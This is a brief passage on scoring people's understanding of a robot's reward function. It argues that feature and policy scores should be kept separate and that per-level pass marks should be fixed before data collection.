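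Sanneman's two components are a reason to keep the feature score and the policy score separate. Someone with a total of 3 could have full marks for features and half marks for policy, and may need help with planning. Someone else with the same total could have half marks for features and full marks for policy. That person may have copied routes and could fail on a new street. The policy score itself also combines two tasks that require different amounts of planning.

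Adding the scores from different levels makes sense when the researcher can say how much an error at each level matters. If people only have to keep out of the robot's way, errors about its weights matter only if they lead to a wrong prediction, so the weight tests should not count. If people also have to correct the reward, the researcher can set a separate pass mark for each level before collecting any data, so that perfect knowledge of the weights can't make up for badly predicted routes.
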